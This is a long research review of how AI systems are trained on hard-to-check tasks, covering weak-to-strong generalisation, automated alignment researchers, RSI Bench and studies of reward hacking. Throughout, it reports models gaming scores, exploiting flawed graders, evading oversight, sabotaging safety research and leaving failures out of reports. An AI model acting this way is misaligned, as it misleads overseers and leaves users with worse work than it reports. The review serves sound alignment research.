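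The paper's main example is deciding from a body of research whether a new AI model is safe to deploy. Suppose reviewers start at even odds, and each of ten papers doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds reach 1,024 to 1, so the chance that the model is unsafe is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the papers provide no evidence if it is wrong. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 5%, or fifty times higher, even if every paper reports its own results correctly. Reviewers who overlook the shared assumption will approve an overconfident assessment, and training on their approval will produce more such assessments.

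Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train a model for hard-to-supervise work. One is to improve the supervision, for example by splitting a judgement into parts that people can check more easily. The other is to train on a related task that people can already check and rely on the skill carrying over. Trainers could teach a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then be good at designing experiments that reveal dishonesty. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model will only learn to predict the results of bad tests. The trainers also can't measure how far the skill has carried over unless they can grade the new experiments. Researchers therefore study the problem on tasks where they know the right answers but the supervisor does not.

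### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the system that people cannot supervise. Their experiments at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy.
2. Train the large model on labels from the small model, including its mistakes.
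3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

Suppose the teacher gets 70 of 100 test questions right and the ceiling is 90. The student gets 66 of those 70 right and 14 of the 30 the teacher got wrong, for a total of 80. Its PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that copied the teacher exactly would score 70 and have a PGR of zero.

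A student can outperform its teacher because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires, and the teacher's labels mainly draw out this ability. The teacher's mistakes also seem hard to copy. Larger students agreed with these mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they were trained to match every label.

On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when taught by a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size.

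The results were worst for preference reward models, which had to predict the ChatGPT response people would choose. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Of the three kinds of task, this is the closest to training with an unclear criterion. The experiment also stopped before training a policy against the reward model, and such a policy could exploit the reward model's remaining mistakes.

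Students picked up the teacher's errors if training went on too long. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the performance gap recovered (PGR), but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly shows mathematically that the student's gain depends on the teacher's quality and shrinks with too much training on the teacher's labels.

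Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising superhuman models could be harder than their experiments suggest. Pretraining text contains many examples of human-level work, so human-level abilities may be unusually easy to elicit. Future models will probably also know a lot about how people think, which could make a human supervisor's mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's mistakes.

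### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23.

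Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared their findings and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Their best method reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Each agent had a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human-tuned PGR.

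The method would probably score somewhat below 0.97 on new questions. The agents never received the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to suit those questions. They also gamed the score by exploiting flaws in the datasets and the scoring system. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the old ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

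One of the agents' legitimate methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher's label as evidence that could be wrong. Before training, the student chooses between the two responses under several wordings of the question and in both orders. The method combines these choices with an estimate of how reliable the teacher is on similar cases. Suppose the student gives response A a 70% chance of being the better one, while the teacher chooses B and is right 60% of the time in such cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

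$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61,$$

so the method overrules the teacher. If the student gives A only a 52% chance, the result is 0.42, and the teacher's choice stands. The student then trains on these probabilities, and its improved predictions help to correct the labels for another round.

The researchers tested the two best methods on new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics problems and pieces of code were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's initial predictions, which were much weaker on code.

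Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and data about which responses people found more helpful. The score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was the Bayesian method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have performed. They think the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels, as in the 52% case above. They had tried only one simple way of eliciting those preferences, so a better one might have worked.

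The study directly tests improvement on a measurable proxy for an unclear aim. Anthropic wants people to be able to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge. Nobody can measure progress on that directly, so the agents maximised PGR for one pair of small models on one dataset. The gains carried over well to mathematics and partly to code, but there was no measurable improvement in a production model.

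Anthropic hopes that a sufficiently general method could train models to evaluate agents on vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project. But the researchers noticed the failures on code and in production only because they had labels to check against. They could not calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR) on work that nobody can grade.

### Several benchmarks instead of one

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and unsupported claims, in small open models. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on a single GPU.

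Three to five public benchmarks measured each behaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises neglecting any of the benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced performance on tests of knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following.

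The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model, and 74% of the methods trained the model partly on its own outputs. This was self-improvement, although outside tests showed which methods worked.

The fixes did work outside the benchmarks that the agents had optimised for. For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then selected the leading method that did best on that benchmark. It outperformed the untrained model in nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

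Using several benchmarks seems to have helped the improvements generalise, because they did not generalise when the agents optimised only one. It is harder to raise scores on every benchmark with a single trick when the benchmarks have different flaws.

The agents' methods also beat proposals from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but none of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from those 39.

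In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than the main experiments, because Sonnet 5 was optimising against Petri itself.

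These behaviours were all familiar enough to have benchmarks, but Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have one. It did not test whether the improvements would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Hidden tests of AI research

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, December 2026) presents a broader test of whether agents can improve AI systems. It has 45 research tasks in ten areas, including choosing training data, designing model architectures and building evaluators. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors. The benchmark comes from the AI company Scale AI, and about 60 researchers contributed tasks.

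An agent starts with a working baseline and has up to 12 hours of computing time on an H100 GPU. It can check its progress on validation data as often as it likes, but its final score comes from a hidden test. As in the previous study, the score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result that the agent closes. On one task the baseline solves 11% of problems, so an agent that reaches 74% scores $(74-11)/(100-11)$, or 71%.

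GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 13 models, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. The agents fell short partly because they stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. But scores are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9%.

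The 29.7% isn't comparable with the PGR of 0.97. The agents in the weak-to-strong study had far more time and could see their test scores as they worked. A PGR of 1 is also a level that a trained model has actually reached, whereas a perfect score on RSI Bench may be impossible.

RSI Bench also covers only research problems that people have already defined and chosen a score for. It does not test whether an agent can choose a problem worth solving or notice when a score no longer measures what it was meant to. A gain found within 12 GPU-hours might disappear in a much larger model, as may have happened when Wen and colleagues tried their method in production.

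### Is there a generalisation barrier?

Researchers disagree about whether training on well-defined tasks also makes models better at vaguer ones. According to the December 2025 essay *AI in 2025*, transfer from tasks with a verifier to tasks without one "remains unclear even after two years of trying". The discussion that followed was mainly about whether a "generalisation barrier" separates work that is easy to check from work that is not.

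The best argument for a barrier is that AI companies act as if there were one. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes firms that sell AI companies training environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. AI companies would have less reason to buy these if practice in mathematics and programming already taught models these skills. But even if some skill carries over, companies might buy them because direct practice is cheaper.

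*A Bear Case* goes further, predicting that reinforcement learning will not meaningfully generalise beyond domains with easy verification, and that feedback from AI judges may add only a fixed improvement. It also doubted that longer reasoning would solve mathematics, which has since proved too pessimistic. But mathematics is easy to check, so that error is only weak evidence against the forecast for domains that are hard to check.

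One argument against a barrier between checkable and uncheckable work is that models trained with reinforcement learning are much better than models with only pretraining at explaining a research paper and suggesting useful follow-up experiments. Practice on checkable tasks could plausibly teach habits that help with almost any work, such as backtracking after a mistake, keeping clear notes and reading the documentation before starting. Someone who believes in a barrier can accept this but expect the benefit to run out once a model has learned those habits.

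Bowkis and colleagues offer another explanation for models' success at tasks such as writing. People can judge ordinary writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on it directly with human feedback, and the skill need not have come from mathematics or code. Separating the two explanations requires comparing models trained with different rewards.

In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on mathematics with a verifier improved a base model's conversation 45% as much as training on chat with a preference model did. For the Llama model, which could already hold a conversation, the figure was only 17%.

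In the discussion of *AI in 2025*, one participant guessed that less than 10% of the improvement on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that can't be checked. Another guessed that matching direct training would take three to ten times as many examples from a nearby checkable domain. If gains grew in proportion to the number of examples, each indirect example would be worth between a tenth and a third of a direct one. The two guesses measure different things but are not far apart, so part of the dispute is about how much transfer there must be before "barrier" is the wrong word.

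The two views still make different predictions about longer training. If there is a barrier, more practice on checkable tasks should help with vaguer ones at first and then stop helping, and developers will have to keep building separate training for each new skill. If there is no barrier, performance on vaguer tasks should keep rising, perhaps more slowly, and models should become good at skills nobody built an environment for. Conversation scores in Yin and colleagues' experiment levelled off when training used a verifier, which fits the first prediction, but the runs were short.

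People can also judge conversation. For harder cases, Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can evaluate but non-experts cannot, or completed research projects whose results are too recent for the model to have seen. Trainers could apply the first idea to treatment plans like the one in the bicarbonate question. They would train one copy of a model on medical exam questions with answer keys, and another on ratings of its plans by people without medical training. Doctors would then grade plans from both copies at several points during training. If the first copy's plans kept improving along with its exam results, that would be evidence against a barrier. If the second copy's ratings rose while its grades from doctors fell, it would have learned to exploit the raters' mistakes.

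## Whether habits learned from flawed rewards spread

A model that had learned to impress raters who lacked medical training might also mislead people about other subjects, or it might use the same tactic only in treatment plans, depending on what the flawed reward taught it.

### A trick, a habit or an aim

The narrowest thing a model can learn from a flawed reward is a trick that earned reward in one setting. For example, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that marks difficult software tests so that the testing program skips them, without reasoning about its reward. A model could also learn a broader habit of looking successful, and describe unfinished work as complete in any kind of task. Or it could learn to aim for reward itself, in which case it would work out what its grader favours and do that.

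All three possibilities can look the same during training. Suppose a judge accepts the words "careful dosing" as a warning about overcorrection, and the model learns to write them instead of a real warning. Trainers could test what it has learned by giving it an unrelated task, reporting on a failed experiment, and varying what it believes about the grader. If the model reported failures honestly before training, its behaviour on this task should differ depending on which of the three possibilities is true.

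| What training taught | Model believes the grader rewards impressive results | Model believes the grader rewards admitting failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trick | Admits the failure | Admits the failure |
| A habit of looking successful | Hides the failure | Hides the failure |
| An aim of getting reward | Hides the failure | Admits the failure |

Trainers need both columns because a habit and an aim look the same in the first, and an aim and a trick look the same in the second. Real models can also have a mixture of all three.

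Højmark and colleagues recorded a case that is hard to explain well unless the model had an aim. They asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. This answer did not make the model look successful to the user, who had asked for an odd number.

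A habit can also pass to new models through their training data, without any generalisation. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality using a reward model that happened to favour mentions of goblins and other mischievous creatures. The trained models mentioned such creatures more often, OpenAI used some of their outputs to train later models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up with the same habit. Researchers who find an old habit in a new model therefore need to check its training data before concluding that the habit generalised.

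### Teaching a model to cheat at small things

To test whether cheating generalises, researchers used a language model to write 8,993 tasks. Each prompt explained how the model's reward would be calculated, listed the commands it could use and made clear that cheating was forbidden. The tasks varied in how much harm the cheating would do and in whether the model would have to evade oversight to avoid being caught.

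The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where the harm was minor. Its rate of successful cheating on tasks that required serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. When they fine-tuned it only on tasks without oversight, its success rate at cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini generalised less.

Each task called for different actions, so the model could not have succeeded by repeating a memorised one. But the prompts all had a similar structure and included the reward formula, so the model may have learned to look for the action with the highest reward only in prompts of this kind. The researchers also wrote tasks in which cheating was not rewarded, which could distinguish a model that cheats for reward from one that misbehaves regardless. People who checked a sample found that only 64% of these tasks worked as intended, compared with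 88% of the tasks that rewarded cheating, so the results rely mainly on the latter.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained to game harmless tasks also misbehaved in other ways. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) accept that such training can lead to worse behaviour but consider the earlier study's tasks unrealistic.

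This objection applies less to *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which studied environments from Anthropic's own production training. According to Rogero, learning to hack these environments greatly increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback then removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have missed it.

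### Permission to cheat

Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that hacking the reward is acceptable. The model can still hack, but the other misbehaviour spreads less. In a related experiment from October 2025, Anthropic trained a model on examples of cheating on software tests, paired with prompts that asked for it. The model did not learn to cheat on prompts that didn't ask for it.

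Rogero notes that researchers do not fully understand why this works. Training may have less to change because the prompt already makes the behaviour likely. If a model cheats with probability $p$ under a given prompt, the gradient of $\ln p$ with respect to the log-odds of cheating is $1-p$. An example of cheating therefore pushes the log-odds up with a strength of 0.95 if the model would have cheated 5% of the time, but only 0.10 if the prompt asks for cheating and the model would already comply 90% of the time. Training may also be less likely to teach the model to cheat against instructions, because the model was following them when it cheated.

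The method has gaps. *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), which Rogero cites, reports that common interventions can hide the misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. Rogero also says that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other safeguards. The method doesn't fix the reward either, so a policy with permission to exploit a medical rubric can still learn to write long answers full of disclaimers, even if it does not become deceptive elsewhere.

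### Gaming after ordinary training

In these experiments, researchers taught models to cheat or studied environments that models could hack. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning also makes models more likely to exploit a flawed task. They built eight settings, three of which involve code or a command line. In one, a customer service agent must give every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measure whether it omits the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, the model must summarise several articles, but the file for one of them is empty. The model games the task if it invents a summary that passes an automatic check and doesn't mention that the file was empty.

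They compared four open models before and after this training. Every model gamed the tasks more often afterwards, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. (A 170% rise would take a rate from 10% to 27%.) The smallest increase was in OLMo, which had already learned from other reasoning models' outputs before this training. Averaged over the four models, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

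The rise in gaming outside coding is interesting because a trick learned on programming problems would not help a customer service agent. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cannot tell how much of it comes from exploits that earned reward in training and how much from the reasoning style that training teaches. Some of the earlier models also made too little progress on the complicated tasks to game them, so part of the increase reflects greater ability. The customer service measure counts negative differences as zero and can therefore overstate gaming. If a model left out the link for 20% of both groups and the researchers ran 100 conversations with each, chance alone would give an average gaming rate of about 2%.

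Another of their experiments is evidence that the models were not strongly aiming for reward. They told models to skip any task they could not solve, and the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it was 7%. If the models still expected the check to require an answer for every task, skipping one would have meant less reward. Fabrication in this setting looks more like a habit of handing in something complete, which models can break when given a clear alternative. The same remedy worked less well on programming problems with an incorrect test.

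Telling models not to use a specific exploit also helped in most cases, but general instructions can fail. In METR results that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked its task in 80% of attempts both by default and when asked not to cheat, and in 95% when asked to use only the methods the designer probably intended. Developers rarely know every exploit in advance, so they usually have to rely on general instructions.

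### Changing beliefs about the grader

Researchers can test whether a model has a given aim by changing what it believes its grader wants. Putting a claim about what the grader wants in the prompt is unreliable, because the model may not believe it. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on invented articles, papers and textbook passages written as though the claim were true.

One such belief would not be enough. Suppose the documents state that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a repeated operation in Python, over the longer for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be seeking reward, but it may also have inferred that users like them, or simply have read about them a lot. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority and trained two copies of the model on opposite claims:

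1. The first copy learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and the user prefers for-loops.
2. The second learns that the grader rewards for-loops and the user prefers comprehensions.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the "grader gap" is the first copy's rate of comprehensions minus the second's.

Some invented numbers show how this separates the explanations.

| What drives the model | Comprehensions, first copy | Comprehensions, second copy | Grader gap |
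| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A taste for comprehensions | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| The user's preference | 10% | 90% | −80 |
| The grader's preference | 90% | 10% | +80 |

A habit of looking successful should not produce a gap either, because neither style makes code look more finished. In other versions, the opposing authority was OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between the other authorities stayed close to zero. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more responsive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

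The pattern also appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The early version behaved much the same whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on that belief. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify records, had the same result. A good score on either test would therefore be weak evidence that the late version would stay honest once it believed nobody was grading it.

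Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose motives they knew more about. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models to hack rewards. One, based on gpt-oss-120b, had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other had learned the hacking less thoroughly, and its gap changed far less. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The measurements correctly identified which authority each of the three had been trained to please on a set of short programming tasks, one of the four coding tests used.

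The original gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points, so a positive gap is not unusual, and a change during training is more informative than a single reading. Even a change could have another cause, because later versions of o3 may have learned the documents about graders better. The flat gaps between other authorities do not rule this out, since a model with no preference between two authorities has no gap however well it remembers their wishes. The test also does not show why a model pursues reward. It may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

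### Overselling in everyday work

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that current models have a broad tendency of the second kind, which he calls "apparent-success-seeking". The models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He sees this mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program cannot easily check.

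For example, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report, and it tended to skip those where it was most likely to fail visibly. When he asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it had not. Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but runs that cheated could look better to the reviewer while achieving less. Using such reviews as the reward in training would reinforce the cheating.

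Greenblatt mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. A model could score higher by quietly leaving out a risky section than by attempting it and failing. Penalties for length, or for running out of space, could also encourage models to finish early. He suspects the models have a collection of drives and rules of thumb that did well in training, along with reasoning that excuses them, rather than one coherent goal of appearing successful. He treats the lack of effort he sees on conceptual and writing tasks as a related problem with partly separate causes.

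The claim rests mostly on his own use of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and on other people's impressions. He acknowledges that his use is unusual, since he often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on very hard problems, and that he cannot always tell misalignment from lack of ability. Tasks that are hard to check are often also hard to do, so a model that only lacked ability would fail on some of the same tasks. But lack of ability does not explain why the model's reports leave out failures that it can describe when asked.

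Five months earlier, an Anthropic researcher, evhub (2025), had taken a more favourable view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, calling most current models "pretty well aligned" while remaining very worried about future ones. The two judgements are partly about different things. A model can have good values by most people's standards and still give a misleading account of a long research project.

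Rogero reports that Transluce, a research organisation, has since examined transcripts of real coding sessions and found high rates of false claims of success and of attempts to weaken monitoring or review. It rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe. This shows that overselling also occurs outside Greenblatt's own projects, although coding is easier to check than most of the work he has in mind.

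A developer also built a small test after an AI assistant gamed one of his evaluations. He gave four models a spam filter's instructions and its test messages, and asked them to add new and different examples to the instructions. Copying the test messages would raise the filter's score without making it better at recognising spam. In 20 attempts each, Qwen3-coder copied test messages 15 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11 times, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied one outright. The models disclosed the copying in only two of these 26 cases. The tendency to copy therefore differs greatly between models, at least on this task.

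The developer proposes scoring each task twice, once with a measure a model can game and once with one it cannot, and treating the difference as the amount of success that is only apparent. This would work for the spam filter, because anyone can test it on new messages, but nobody has a reliable second score for the tasks that worry Greenblatt most.

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated a roughly 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and a roughly 45% chance that they would almost disappear, on tasks as hard for later models as his were for the models he used. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

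### Whether good habits spread too

Good habits, like bad ones, might spread from one kind of task to another. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction to an otherwise ordinary training mixture. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, the resulting OpenAI model did better than a comparison model trained with the same amount of computation. The benchmarks covered topics including deception, reward hacking and health advice. The count does not show how large the gains were, and many of the benchmarks overlap, but so lopsided a result is unlikely to be chance.

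They then used only health conversations for the trait training, and the model still improved on tests of reward hacking and deception. When they instead left health and science out of the training, the model improved on health questions graded with physicians' rubrics. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, using their own data. The effects were much weaker on other models, perhaps because the data was not good enough for those models or because they had less room to improve.

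A model that aimed at reward could also improve on these benchmarks, because it would behave well wherever good behaviour seemed likely to be rewarded. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model was harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, which suggests a more robust change. Applying the contrastive test to a model before and after trait training would check this more directly.

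In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied which kinds of training generalise. In their tests, Claude acted as an agent in a fictional company and could reach its goal by seriously unethical means. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do this in very similar situations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

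Three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that more closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader audit of behaviour. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

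Training on the test situations themselves reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly this way, had a misbehaviour score close to zero on one of the tests but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Because this describes what often happens, it is compatible with the successes that Kutasov and colleagues report. They showed that some training can spread widely, but they tried many versions of their data, and their first attempts generalised poorly.

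How a set of training examples generalises also depends on what the model has learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended principles before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. The same alignment training could therefore succeed on one model and fail on another.

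Good and bad habits can also spread from different parts of the same training. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it, and Greenblatt thinks that character training has not overcome the overselling he sees. A model may have learned to refuse in plain ethical dilemmas, and also to leave failures out of a long report because graders seldom noticed them. Writing the report may not resemble the dilemmas in its ethical training at all, so the two lessons may rarely conflict.
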